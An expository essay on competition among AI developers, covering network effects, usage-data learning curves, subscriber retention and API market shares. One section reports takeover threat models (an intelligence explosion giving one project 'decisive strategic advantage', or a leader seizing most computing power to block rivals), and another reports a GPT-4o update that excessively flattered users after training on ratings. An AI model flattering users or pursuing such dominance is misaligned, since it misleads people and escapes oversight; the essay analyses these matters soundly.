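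Investors' enthusiasm is weaker evidence against a monopoly than it looks. Korinek and Vipra would expect the same rush of money into a market about to tip, since investors would be paying for a chance at the monopoly. Asoni and colleagues also limit their conclusion to AI as a personal tool. If developers build models into marketplaces, or come to rely heavily on data from their own users, network effects could return.

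When services are close substitutes, even a small lead in quality can win the whole market. In the model of two services, A was 1 point better and took 55% of the market without any network effect, because tastes ranged from −10 to 10. If tastes had ranged only from −1 to 1, the same lead would have given A every customer. A follower therefore does well when its model is close in quality and it also offers something else, such as a lower price, strength in a particular kind of work, or a model that customers can run on their own computers. Sacks expects cheap open-weight models to win a large share of customers for this reason, even though they are somewhat less capable. A follower can also do well if the leader keeps changing, since customers then have a reason to keep dealing with several providers.

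*The smart second mover*, an essay by Saa-Requejo and a co-author, extends the argument to Europe. If intelligence becomes a commodity, meaning a standard product that many suppliers sell at close to cost, the companies that build models will make little money from them, and the profits will go to whoever uses AI best. The essay therefore argues that Europe should stop trying to match American and Chinese models and become a fast and skilful user of them, as Germany and the United States were of British inventions in the nineteenth century. "Second" here means second to adopt a technology that others invented, so the essay argues for doing without a frontier model rather than owning the second-best one.

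The essay is less confident about the market than its title suggests. Its authors fear that European industry could end up like European hotels, which pay fees of up to 30% to a single booking platform. They want the European Union to force the market for models open if necessary, with rules that make it easy to switch suppliers. A smart second mover thus needs the leaders to keep competing, which the authors do not assume will happen by itself.

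Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, made the best-known statement of this view for countries in *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* (2025). He expects an advantage in AI to bring a "proportionate advantage in economic growth and national power", unlike in a sprint, where a slight advantage in speed decides who gets the gold medal. AI has no single finish line, because the technology improves continuously and different countries lead in different parts of it. Many nations benefited from electricity and the internet, and one nation's gain did not come at another's expense.

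Ng's claim corresponds to a weak network effect in the formula for A's share. Without a network effect, each extra point of quality adds 5 percentage points to A's share. When n is 8, each point adds 25. Both relationships are proportionate until A has the whole market, but a follower can survive when each point adds 5 and probably can't when it adds 25. In the same letter, Ng warns that a high growth rate, compounded over a few years, can become "an unstoppable force", and he sees a path for China to overtake the United States through its momentum. This is hard to reconcile with purely proportionate results, unless the follower can build up momentum too.

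Others also object to the idea of a finish line. *The Myth of the AI Race* (Kahl, 2026) criticises the American government for treating AI as a contest with a single victor when the two countries are on different paths. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar cited in Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 73*, calls AI a complex sprawl of technologies and says it is unclear where the race is taking place.

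On this view, a strong second place is nearly as good as first for a country, and often good enough for a company. The follower earns somewhat less but may also spend less, since it can learn from the leader's successes and mistakes. The main risk for companies, identified by Korinek and Vipra, is that if several models are good enough for most customers, competition may push prices so low that neither the leader nor the follower can pay for its next model.

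### A lead in capability compounds

The last view, which doesn't depend on customers, goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

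Good was comparing machines with humans. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what an intelligence explosion would mean for competing developers. Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete domination of the world. Whether the leading project gains one depends on how long the explosion takes compared with the gap between projects. If it takes a few days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

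The capability feedback that Korinek and Vipra describe is a milder form of the same process, and it could begin long before any machine is ultraintelligent. A laboratory with a better internal model could keep pulling ahead, as long as further progress did not get harder too fast.

An example shows how the lead would grow. Suppose developer A needs 12 months for its first major improvement. Each improved model halves the time needed for the next improvement, so later ones take 6, 3 and 1.5 months. Developer B follows the same schedule but starts six months later.

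| Months since A started | Improvements A has completed | Improvements B has completed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 22.5 | 4 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

B is never more than six months behind, yet the gap in capability more than quadruples. The leader's advantage in capability can therefore grow even when the lag in months stays the same. If each improvement were twice as hard as the one before, the added difficulty would cancel the benefit of the better model. Every improvement would then take 12 months, and the gap would stay at half an improvement.

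The halving can't go on forever. With these numbers, A would complete infinitely many improvements by month 24, so it would have to be slowed by some limit, such as a shortage of chips or the time needed for experiments. B would then reach the same limit within about six months. A's lead would become permanent only if A used those months to secure a lasting advantage, such as by acquiring most of the world's computing power or preventing B from continuing. Bostrom's argument thus depends on what A can do with a temporary lead, as well as on how large the lead becomes.

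Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, comes close to this view about countries today. On 14 May 2026 it published a paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028, arguing that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier models, and that their main task was not to squander it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026), Anthropic told policymakers that the United States could lock in a lasting advantage through 2028 if it closed the loopholes in its controls. Three weeks later Anthropic published a report on its progress towards recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called arguably the most important development of the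 period.

An advantage through 2028 is much less than world domination, and Anthropic's case rests on chips as well as feedback. The company also competes with the Chinese developers that tighter controls would hold back. Its position still differs sharply from Sacks's. The United States should sell its technology as widely as it safely can if users and platforms decide the race, but if capability compounds, selling computing power to the wrong buyer could give away the lead.

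Sacks rejects the idea of a compounding lead. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that in August 2025 he said the top models were clustered together and kept "leapfrogging each other". On a late 2025 podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), he added that the usual story, in which developers build an automated AI researcher and then use it to reach human-level general intelligence, has the steps in the wrong order. A researcher has to set goals and change direction when something fails, so building one may require general intelligence first.

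Feedback doesn't require a complete artificial researcher, which weakens the second objection. If AI does half of the work, people can finish the rest sooner. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies. He has an interest in the claim because he runs Anthropic, and writing code is only part of research, but this is the kind of partial automation that Korinek and Vipra had in mind. The leapfrogging is better evidence against a runaway lead, at least up to 2025. But the feedback depends on the models that laboratories use internally, and public rankings compare only released models.

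Second place is hardest to value on this view. The follower may be profitable, respected and only a few months behind while AI improves slowly. If progress speeds up, the same gap could leave a company unable to compete or a country unable to defend itself, and this would be hard to foresee from sales figures.

### Where the predictions differ

The four views overlap, and Korinek and Vipra contribute to two of them. A small number of surviving developers would fit every view except close substitution, so other evidence is needed to tell the rest apart. If customers move freely between providers but few developers can pay their bills, cost is the more likely reason that so few survive. Lock-in is more likely if customers rarely move even when a rival is better or cheaper. A compounding lead should appear in the models' capabilities before it appears in market share.

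| What to observe | Users and platforms lock in | Few can afford the frontier | Close substitutes | Lead compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from usage data | Large, and still growing for the biggest provider | Useful but not decisive | Small, or soon level off | Minor compared with gains from AI-assisted research |
| Customer switching | Rare, and rarer over time | Common while several providers survive | Common, and many customers use several providers | Increasingly towards the leader on difficult work |
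| Lock-in through defaults, memory and app platforms | Strong enough to hold customers against a better rival | Strongest for owners of clouds, devices and office software | Weak | Too weak to save a provider whose model falls far behind |
| The follower's lag | Grows as the leader gains users | Short for those who can pay, long for the rest | Short, with frequent changes of leader | Covers a growing gap in capability, even if the months stay the same |
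| Number of solvent developers | One or two | A few, and fewer if costs outgrow revenue | Many, including cheaper and specialised ones | Possibly several at first, then one dominant developer |

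## Does usage data make the leader's model better?

Usage data protects a leader only if it makes the product noticeably better and rivals can't get the same improvement elsewhere. A popular chatbot collects a lot of information about what people want, but its developer learns less from a typical conversation than a search company learns from a click, and has other ways to improve its model.

### From a conversation to a better model

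A chatbot's provider can record what users ask, how they rephrase a question after a poor answer, and whether they copy, edit or abandon the result. It can also ask users for their opinion. Hagiu lists several methods that chatbot companies had introduced by January 2024, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, a choice between several answers, and contests in which users vote on answers from AI and from people. The provider of a coding assistant can also record whether programmers accept or reject each suggestion. An agent, which carries out a task over many steps, produces a log of what it tried and whether it worked.

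Developers can use these records for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers, such as a draft that a user has corrected. They can also use them for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then adjust the main model so that its answers score higher. Finally, they can look through conversations for tasks on which the model fails and pay experts to write examples of those tasks. Finding failures takes only a sample of conversations, so a provider with 10 million users may learn nearly as much this way as one with 100 million.

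### Where the loop can break

A search engine records within seconds which link a user clicks and whether they come back to try another. Thousands of people type the same popular queries, so accidental clicks average out. But a conversation with a chatbot can run for pages, and few people ask for the same thing in the same words. A user who stops typing may be satisfied or may have given up.

Ratings can even make a model worse, because people sometimes rate answers highly for agreeing with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. It later said that one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

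Providers never train their general models on some of the most useful conversations. Many chatbots let users opt out of training, and providers usually promise not to train on business customers' data. Hagiu gives the example of ChatGPT Enterprise, where a company's customised model improves as its employees use it, but the generic model doesn't learn from that use. The customisation makes the company harder for rivals to win over, but it doesn't improve the model for other customers.

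Rivals can also buy data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports that AI laboratories are exhausting public data and turning to private sources, with deals reaching hundreds of millions of dollars. *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) concludes that firms' ability to trade data will be a key factor in whether market power in AI emerges and lasts. A company can sometimes use what a rival has learned without buying its data. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) examines a small search company that drew some of its search suggestions from the market leader's autocomplete service.

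Synthetic data, which computers generate, is another substitute. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 estimate, made before GPT-5's release, that it would make up about 70% of that model's training data. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry*, which argues against early antitrust intervention, adds that having suitable data can matter more than having a lot of it. For example, a face-recognition system for a large American city would do better with 100,000 varied faces than with a million of one sex or race. The article also acknowledges that relying too heavily on synthetic data can make a model worse.

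Companies can buy data, but the one with the most users often has more money to spend on it. Schrepel and Pentland (2023), in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, expected large providers to use their revenue to buy databases that small ones could not afford. This advantage is an economy of scale, which a newcomer with rich investors can match.

### The shape of the learning curve

A learning curve shows how much better a product gets as its maker collects more data. Suppose usage data can improve an AI assistant by at most 8 quality points, and every 10 million conversations close half the remaining gap. The first 10 million add 4 points, the next 10 million add 2, and the next add 1. The leader collects 20 million conversations a year and the follower 10 million. The table compares this flattening curve with a straight line on which every 10 million conversations add 2 points.

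| Year | Leader's conversations so far (millions) | Follower's conversations so far (millions) | Quality gap, flattening curve | Quality gap, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 0.2 | 10 |

With the flattening curve, the leader's advantage in data grows fivefold while its advantage in quality almost disappears. In the earlier model of two services with no network effect, a quality gap of 2 points gave the leader 60% of the market, whereas a gap of 0.2 points gives it 51%.

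These figures assume that old conversations stay useful. If they became useless after a year, the leader would always have 20 million useful ones and the follower 10 million, so the gap would stay at 2 points. Data about news, prices and new programming tools goes out of date in this way, so the leader may keep an advantage in those areas even though the curve flattens.

Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, add firms that set prices and plan ahead. In their basic model, customers value each of two products at a fixed amount plus an amount that depends on how much its maker has learned from past customers. In each period, the firms compete on price, and one of them wins all the customers and their data. A firm will sell below cost today if it expects the data to bring enough profit later.

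The firm with less data can still win if its product is sufficiently better in other respects. Let d₀ be the leader's advantage from data today, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be its advantage one period from now, two periods from now and later, comparing a future in which the leader always wins with one in which the follower always does. Let δ be the value today of one dollar of profit in the next period. The follower then needs to be better by at least

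(1 − δ) × (d₀ + δd₁ + δ²d₂ + …).

On the flattening curve, if the leader starts with 20 million conversations, the follower starts with 10 million, and winning a period adds 10 million more, the values of d are 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. If δ is 0.9, the follower needs an advantage of only about 0.36 points, perhaps from a better design, even though it is 2 points behind on data today. It wins by selling below cost at first and earning the money back later. On the straight line, every d is 2, so the follower needs an advantage of 2 points.

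The follower also needs patient investors, because the advantage it needs on the flattening curve rises from 0.36 to 1.33 points if δ is 0.5. If both products have to be free, customers compare only today's quality, so the follower needs the full 2 points again. A data lead may therefore have protected Google's free search engine better than it protects AI developers who charge for their models, although free chatbots are more like search.

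According to Korinek and Vipra, Gans showed that learning from data can favour the lagging firm if the returns diminish quickly enough. In the example, 10 million more conversations would improve the follower's assistant by 2 points and the leader's by 1, so the follower gains more from the next customer. But if the firms have the same learning curve and their products are otherwise equally good, the leader in Hagiu and Wright's model keeps winning, because it never has less data than its rival. To get ahead, the follower has to offer a better product or learn more from each conversation.

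Hagiu and Wright also examine an S-shaped curve, on which data is useless until a firm has collected some minimum amount. If neither firm has reached that minimum, a technical advance that lowers it for everyone helps the leader, which will get there first. Once both firms are on the rising part of the curve, an advance that brings them closer to the top helps the follower. Early users of a new kind of product, such as an agent for a task that nobody has automated, may therefore influence the outcome more than users of a mature chatbot do.

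The condition for winning is the same for across-user and within-user learning, but the winner earns less from within-user learning. Customers know that the product will become harder to leave as it adapts to them, so they demand a lower price at the start. In the basic model, customers have no reason to care what others are currently choosing if a product has only one kind of learning, but they do if it combines the two. Someone whose history will tie them to a search engine wants to choose the one that will also learn from the most other people. Hagiu and Wright conclude that Google probably has a real network effect for this reason, even though trying Bing is free. A chatbot that remembers its user and learns from everyone could have one too.

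In their model, forcing the leader to share its data can also hurt customers. Suppose each firm's product costs 5 to supply. The leader's is worth 12 to customers, while the follower's is worth 11 now and will be worth 13 after a year of data. Without sharing, the follower charges 4 in the first year to get the data, which leaves customers with a gain of 7. If the follower will get the data by law next year anyway, it has no reason to charge less than 5. The leader can then keep every customer at a price of 6, which leaves them with a gain of only 6. Customers gain nothing later to make up for this, because the follower would have won without sharing too.

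Sharing the data helps customers when the follower could not have caught up alone. If the follower's product were worth 10 without the data and 12 with it, customers would gain 5 a year without sharing and 7 once the follower had the data.

### Measured returns in web search

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality*, worked with Cliqz, a small search engine, to test how user data affected its results. They kept the algorithm fixed, varied how much data it could use, and had people rate the results. More data about rare queries improved the results for those queries. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic in their data and explained the overall differences in quality between search engines.

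This result shows how more data can stop improving the results for any one query but still improve the engine as a whole. Suppose an engine needs 20 searches for a query before it can rank the results well, and one search in 10 million is for a particular spare part. An engine that has handled a billion searches has seen that query about 100 times, while one that has handled 50 million has seen it about five times. Both engines have enough data for common searches such as the weather, but the larger one keeps its advantage because people keep searching for other rare things.

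Hagiu and Wright cite Schaefer and colleagues (2018), who found that search results improve with more data on previous searches and that personal information is especially valuable. Search therefore combines learning across users with learning about each user, and this combination can create a network effect.

More data does not necessarily bring many more users. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's search logs to estimate how additional data would affect the relevance of results. They concluded that sharing Google's query and click data with Microsoft might have only a limited effect on market shares. In their model, correcting people's beliefs about Google and Bing and removing obstacles to choosing between them would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points.

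The two studies are compatible. Cliqz was far smaller than Bing, so additional data would probably improve its results more. But better results don't help a search engine much if people never try it. Klein and colleagues thought data sharing was necessary for more competition in search but probably not sufficient.

### Evidence from language models

Most questions to a chatbot are rare too, but rarity matters less for a chatbot than for a search engine. A language model can apply what it learned from one question to many similar ones, and it has learned from a large body of text before anyone uses it. A search engine that ranks pages by clicks needs some record of which pages satisfied people who made similar searches.

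Indirect market evidence suggests that the loop is weak for general models. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), the number of developers at the economic frontier, which it defines by quality and price, rose from two to eight over three years. OpenAI had by far the most users for much of that time. The Mercatus Center puts ChatGPT's share of chatbot use at 59.5% in January 2025. By then, many rivals had surpassed the original GPT-4. A strong loop should have made it much harder for developers with fewer users to catch up.

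OpenAI's users may have improved its models while rivals made up the difference with more computing power or better methods. Rivals may also have learned from OpenAI's answers through distillation, in which case OpenAI's users helped its competitors too. Korinek and Vipra's view that user data is not the main source of improvement dates from 2024 and is not based on an experiment.

Radsch (2026) is less reassuring, arguing in *Layered Data Layered Power* that dominant platforms use their control over data to lock in customers and enter neighbouring markets. If so, the relevant data includes far more than chats. A company with a search engine, an email service and an office suite sees how people work across all of them, and a rival with an excellent chatbot might not be able to buy that information. The OECD's count of developers doesn't rule this out, because the developers it counts include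 large technology companies that own such data.

Coding tools provide better training signals than general chat. A programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion within seconds, and the software can later check whether the accepted code passes its tests or gets deleted. The maker of Cursor, a code editor that combines models from several developers, has used accepted and rejected suggestions to train its own autocomplete model. The company can therefore use data from its application to improve that application, even though it started without a frontier model.

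A rise in the share of accepted suggestions would not show how strong the feedback loop is. A coding tool can raise that share by offering only obvious suggestions. The rise may also come from a better training method, and a smaller sample of data might have worked equally well. A company with no users can get part of the same signal by generating programming problems automatically and checking the answers with tests. But users supply things that artificial problems tend to lack, such as vague instructions, old code and preferences that no test covers.

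Agents could make usage data more valuable because they work inside companies, where tasks take many steps and fail in ways that public text rarely describes. When an agent tries to issue a refund, its provider can see whether the refund went through. But a long task yields only one final result, so it may be unclear which step caused a failure. The most informative logs also contain confidential business records, which customers have good reason to keep out of training.

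### Learning at firms that build on others' models

Many companies adapt somebody else's model instead of training their own. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) calls such a company a deployer and describes how it benefits from a "data flywheel". As people use its application, the deployer learns where the underlying model fails and which instructions work best, so it can adapt later versions of the same model more cheaply.

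In this account, the flywheel does not improve the underlying model. It is a form of within-user learning, with the deployer as the user. Because one deployer's experience does not help other deployers, the flywheel creates a switching cost but not a network effect.

The economic model covers two periods, and a rival developer arrives in the second. Suppose a period of use has made the deployer 40% more efficient at adapting the original AI model, and the original developer's published tools and documentation make it 30% more efficient at adapting the rival's. If the two AI models are equally capable and cost the same to use, the deployer stays with the original. It would switch to the rival's if the published material made it 50% more efficient at adapting that model, instead of 30%.

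The original developer can influence both percentages. When the flywheel is weak, it does best to charge a high fee, publish as much as possible to encourage use, and accept that the deployer will leave. With a stronger flywheel, it keeps the high fee but publishes less to make the rival's model harder to adopt. With a very strong one, it lowers its fee to encourage use and can publish more again. A low price and extensive documentation may therefore come from a developer that expects to keep its customers for a long time.

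Xu and colleagues give the example of coding assistants, where records of accepted and rejected code can help a deployer tune its tests to one family of models. They don't estimate the strength of this effect, but they suggest a way to measure it. A company would give its teams different amounts of experience with one model, then have them all adapt it to new tasks to the same standard of quality. Repeating the experiment with a rival's model would show how much of the experience carries over. If most of it does, the experience makes the deployer better at its work without tying it to a supplier. Companies that already use several models have a strong incentive to build tests and tools that work with all of them.

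### How strong the loop is for chat, coding and specialised uses

For general chat, more usage data probably improves a model only slightly once its developer is as large as the current leaders. The signals from users are noisy, and rivals with fewer users have repeatedly caught up. Schrepel and Pentland expected general models to gain significantly from more users, but they also expected those gains to diminish, so that smaller providers could eventually reach similar quality. Developments since 2023 fit their prediction of diminishing gains better than their prediction of significant ones.

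The loop from usage to better models is probably stronger in coding, where feedback is quick and can partly be checked. A popular coding tool may have an advantage in predicting what programmers want, especially with new software that public data doesn't yet cover. That advantage can go to the tool's maker as easily as to the developer of the underlying model, so it doesn't necessarily favour the leading model.

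The benefit of usage data varies most in specialised uses. Schrepel and Pentland expected moderate returns within a single industry, because a model that has learned from judges is of little use to a sports company. A provider that can pool records from many hospitals or law firms might build a lead that general developers couldn't easily match, since such records are hard to buy. If every customer insists on keeping its data separate, each customer's data improves only its own product, and the provider gains mainly because customers are reluctant to leave.

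A developer could measure how much usage data improves a model by training several copies with the same computing power and methods but different amounts of user data. One copy would get as much as the leader has, another as much as a typical follower has, and a third the follower's amount plus purchased and synthetic data. People who didn't know which copy they were using would then compare them on new tasks, separately for chat, coding and specialised work. Large experiments with users are feasible. Lei and colleagues randomly divided more than 2.3 million people into two groups for 108 days to test what access to the leader's autocomplete data was worth.

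If the third copy performed as well as the first, the leader's users would only be saving it money, and a well-funded rival could make up the difference by spending more. If the third copy was clearly worse, and the gap widened as the leader's data grew, a small lead in users could become a lasting lead in quality.

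## Do customers stay with one AI provider?

An AI provider keeps its lead in users only if customers stay, or if new customers keep choosing it as old ones leave. Economists have begun to measure both using payment and usage records. Their results differ among consumers who subscribe, developers who buy access for their own software, and the much larger group who use chatbots for free.

### Consumers who pay for a subscription

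Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, tracked what Americans paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using anonymised card records from the payments company Fiserv. The records cover 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. Many people have several cards, and a subscription may be charged to one that Fiserv doesn't see. The economists therefore counted a person only in months with at least 20 transactions, which reduced the main sample to 82 million people, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*.

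In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid at least one of the four companies; 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. People with incomes above $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those with incomes below $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people. Nearly all subscribers had a basic plan costing $30 a month or less.

Most subscribers leave their AI provider within a year. Egan and colleagues put annual retention, the share of customers who still pay the same provider a year later, at between 20% and 45%. A Chinese news report on their work, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), gives figures for each company. OpenAI kept 77% of its new subscribers after one month and about 45% after a year. xAI kept 33% after a year, Anthropic 30% and Google 25%, while Netflix and Spotify kept nearly 70%. None of the four AI companies' figures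 is as low as 20%, so they may have been calculated slightly differently from the published range.

OpenAI subscribers who stop paying within a year include both people who switch to a competitor and people who give up paid AI altogether, so retention doesn't show how many switch. Suppose 100 people subscribe and 45 still pay after a year. A rival could build a business on the other 55 if they all switched to it, but it would gain nothing if they all went back to the leader's free version, and the leader would still have them as users. Some may have an account from their employer by then, and others may subscribe again later.

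One company can also dominate a market with high turnover. If 2.9% of consumers pay for AI and 2.4% pay OpenAI, then about 83% of paying consumers are OpenAI customers. To see how a company could hold such a share while losing most of its subscribers each year, suppose A keeps 45% of its customers each year, B keeps 30%, and an equal number of newcomers replaces everyone who leaves. If 80% of newcomers choose A, its share settles at 84%. If newcomers divide evenly, it settles at 56%, even though A's customers are no less loyal. The leader's position therefore depends more on being the first service people think of paying for than on keeping customers.

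The card records leave out free users and companies' accounts, so the study covers most of OpenAI's revenue but only a small part of Anthropic's. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026, down from 75% in 2024, and about 20% of Anthropic's. Co-author Vincent Yao is a paid consultant to Fiserv, which supplied the data, and he and co-author Mark Egan sit on its advisory council without pay. Yao states that Fiserv did not direct the work.

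### How easily one service replaces another

Many subscribers pay for more than one AI service. Jonathan Gropper, a lawyer interviewed in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026), compares them to mechanics who own several types of screwdriver. But Egan and colleagues found that this practice, called multihoming, has declined as each provider's products have become more capable. Somebody who once needed one service for writing and another for programming may now be able to use either for both.

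Switching also rises when a new model comes out. According to 凤凰网's summary, the number of people who come over from another provider or renew is about 25% higher in the month when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model, and 23% higher in the month after. A 25% increase would mean five switchers in every hundred customers instead of four. New models attract some customers, but most people stay with their provider in any given month.

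To find out why people subscribe to more than one service, Egan and colleagues built a structural model, which is a set of equations describing how people choose. They estimated the numbers in the equations from people's actual choices. In the model, a person's decision depends on how much they like AI in general, how much they like each company's service, each service's price and quality, and whether a second subscription is worth having on top of the first.

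The last item is hard to measure. A person may pay both OpenAI and Anthropic because they are enthusiastic about AI, or because each service makes the other more useful. The difference matters for competition because, if Anthropic cut its price, OpenAI could lose a customer in the first case but gain one in the second.

Following the same people over time helps separate the two explanations. This approach builds on a 2007 paper by the economist Matthew Gentzkow. Two people might each pay OpenAI for six months of a year and Anthropic for six months. One pays both from January to June, and the other pays OpenAI until the end of June and Anthropic from July. Their totals are identical, and both evidently like AI, but only the first person's payments give any sign that the services are worth more together. The second person replaced one service with the other.

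The estimates suggest customers are increasingly replacing one provider with another. People differ a great deal in how much they value AI, but much less in which company they prefer. 凤凰网 reports a correlation of 0.89 between tastes for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, where 1 would mean they always rise and fall together. It also reports a price elasticity of about −4.6, so a 10% price increase would reduce the number of paying customers by roughly 46%.

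If a single provider faces that sensitivity, it can't charge much above its running costs. Under the standard rule for setting the most profitable price, it would keep 1 divided by 4.6, or about 22%, of its sales after running costs. In the earlier example of two firms, each kept 60%. At 22%, if customers spend 100 a year, all providers together would keep 22, which is less than one provider's fixed cost of 25. Egan and colleagues therefore expect consumers, rather than AI companies, to receive a large share of the benefits. Nordqvist points out that this forecast depends on the model's assumptions and on how the products develop.

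These findings support the view that AI models are close substitutes, but a follower could still fail. In the model of two services, A needed a network benefit of 9 to take the whole market. If users' preferences ranged only from −3 to 3, instead of −10 to 10, a network benefit of 2 would be enough. When customers are only weakly attached to particular companies, a good follower can win them more easily, but one company also needs a smaller network benefit to take the whole market.

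Egan and colleagues note that customers care so much about quality that a provider would also gain market power if its rivals couldn't match its model. But frontier models had become more alike up to April 2026, when the study's data end.

### Developers who buy access for their software

Companies that build AI into their products usually access a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. They pay by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies this market using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through a single connection. OpenRouter handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025.

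The leading provider changed several times that year. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025. Google then overtook it and reached just over 40% by the middle of the year. In late August, xAI took customers from both with Grok Code Fast 1, a fast, cheap model for programming. Usage shifted even faster between individual models. The ten most popular models in December 2025, none of which existed in February, had about 60% of usage, up from about 30% in September.

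The share of tokens at each rank changed much less than which developers held those ranks. On most days the largest developer had between 25% and 50% of the tokens and the second largest had between 15% and 30%. Developers ranked sixth to tenth together had another 5% to 15%. There was room for a strong second place throughout the year, but no company could count on holding it.

Usage on OpenRouter was more concentrated within individual uses than overall. Demirer and colleagues measured this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A single firm with the whole market scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation scored close to 8,000, about the score of two companies with 89% and 11% of the market. The whole marketplace scored considerably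 lower because different companies led in different uses. A developer that is second or third overall may therefore be first with a particular group of customers.

Many customers also don't need the best model. On an index of test results where the most capable model scored above 0.7 in December 2025, 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. The models used for programming averaged 0.51, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. A model somewhat behind the best could still serve most of this demand at the right price.

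Customers did not choose models on price alone. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test results. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that open-weight models always had less than 30% of the tokens, but their month-by-month account gives a share of 25% in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December. Even 45% is a modest share given the price difference. Customers may see differences in quality that the tests don't measure, or worry about privacy and support. The rise and fall within a single year also suggests that a cheap follower can quickly win and lose a lot of business.

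### What happens when a new model comes out

Demirer and colleagues looked at daily usage for about 20 days before and after several model releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell almost as much as usage of the new model rose. Models from OpenAI and Google hardly lost any usage. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model released the same month, seemed to add new usage without taking much from other models.

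This method can mislead if something else happens at the same time, such as a large customer joining the marketplace. Twenty days may also be too short for a company to test a new model and move its software over. Later in 2025, demand for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose gradually as demand for a DeepSeek model and Claude 3.7 flattened, which looks more like a slow shift between AI providers.

Still, the pattern differs from the card data, where releases do attract customers from other providers. A subscriber can try another chatbot in a few minutes, but a company has to check that thousands of automated requests still produce the right answers, and its instructions may suit the old model better than the new one. *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a workshop summary by MIT FutureTech, describes as surprising that older models often keep their users even on OpenRouter, where changing models is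 very simple. It suggests that testing may be costly, applications may depend on one model, or the models may differ more than they appear to.

The leader on OpenRouter can thus change often without customers leaving their suppliers. If A has all 100 units of usage in a market and B then adds 100 units of new usage, A's share falls to half even though A has lost nothing. Leadership in a fast-growing market depends mostly on who wins new work. Once growth slows, a follower has to take existing work from the leader, and there is less evidence that it can.

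OpenRouter's users are also unusual. Young companies and application developers are overrepresented, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent usage. People who choose a marketplace designed for comparing models probably switch more than the average company. One of the paper's four authors works for both Amazon and a university, and two work for Microsoft. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026) is an updated version that uses only the OpenRouter data. It again finds frequent turnover among the leading models and developers.

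### Many suppliers, one favourite

Surveys and usage records seem to disagree about how much companies multihome. Asoni and colleagues surveyed business leaders and found that companies tend to use several AI providers at once, probably because earlier changes in technology have made them wary of lock-in. In the 2025 version of their paper, Demirer and colleagues used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud for July 2023 to June 2025. The proportion of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50% in that time. But most of those companies concentrated over 90% of their usage on one model, and the economists concluded that they were mainly experimenting.

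Both results can be right, because a survey counts how many suppliers a customer uses, while Azure's records measure how many tokens go to each model. A bank might send 95 million tokens a month to one model and 5 million to another that it is testing. A manager there would tell a survey that the bank uses two models, but the records would show 95% of its tokens going to one.

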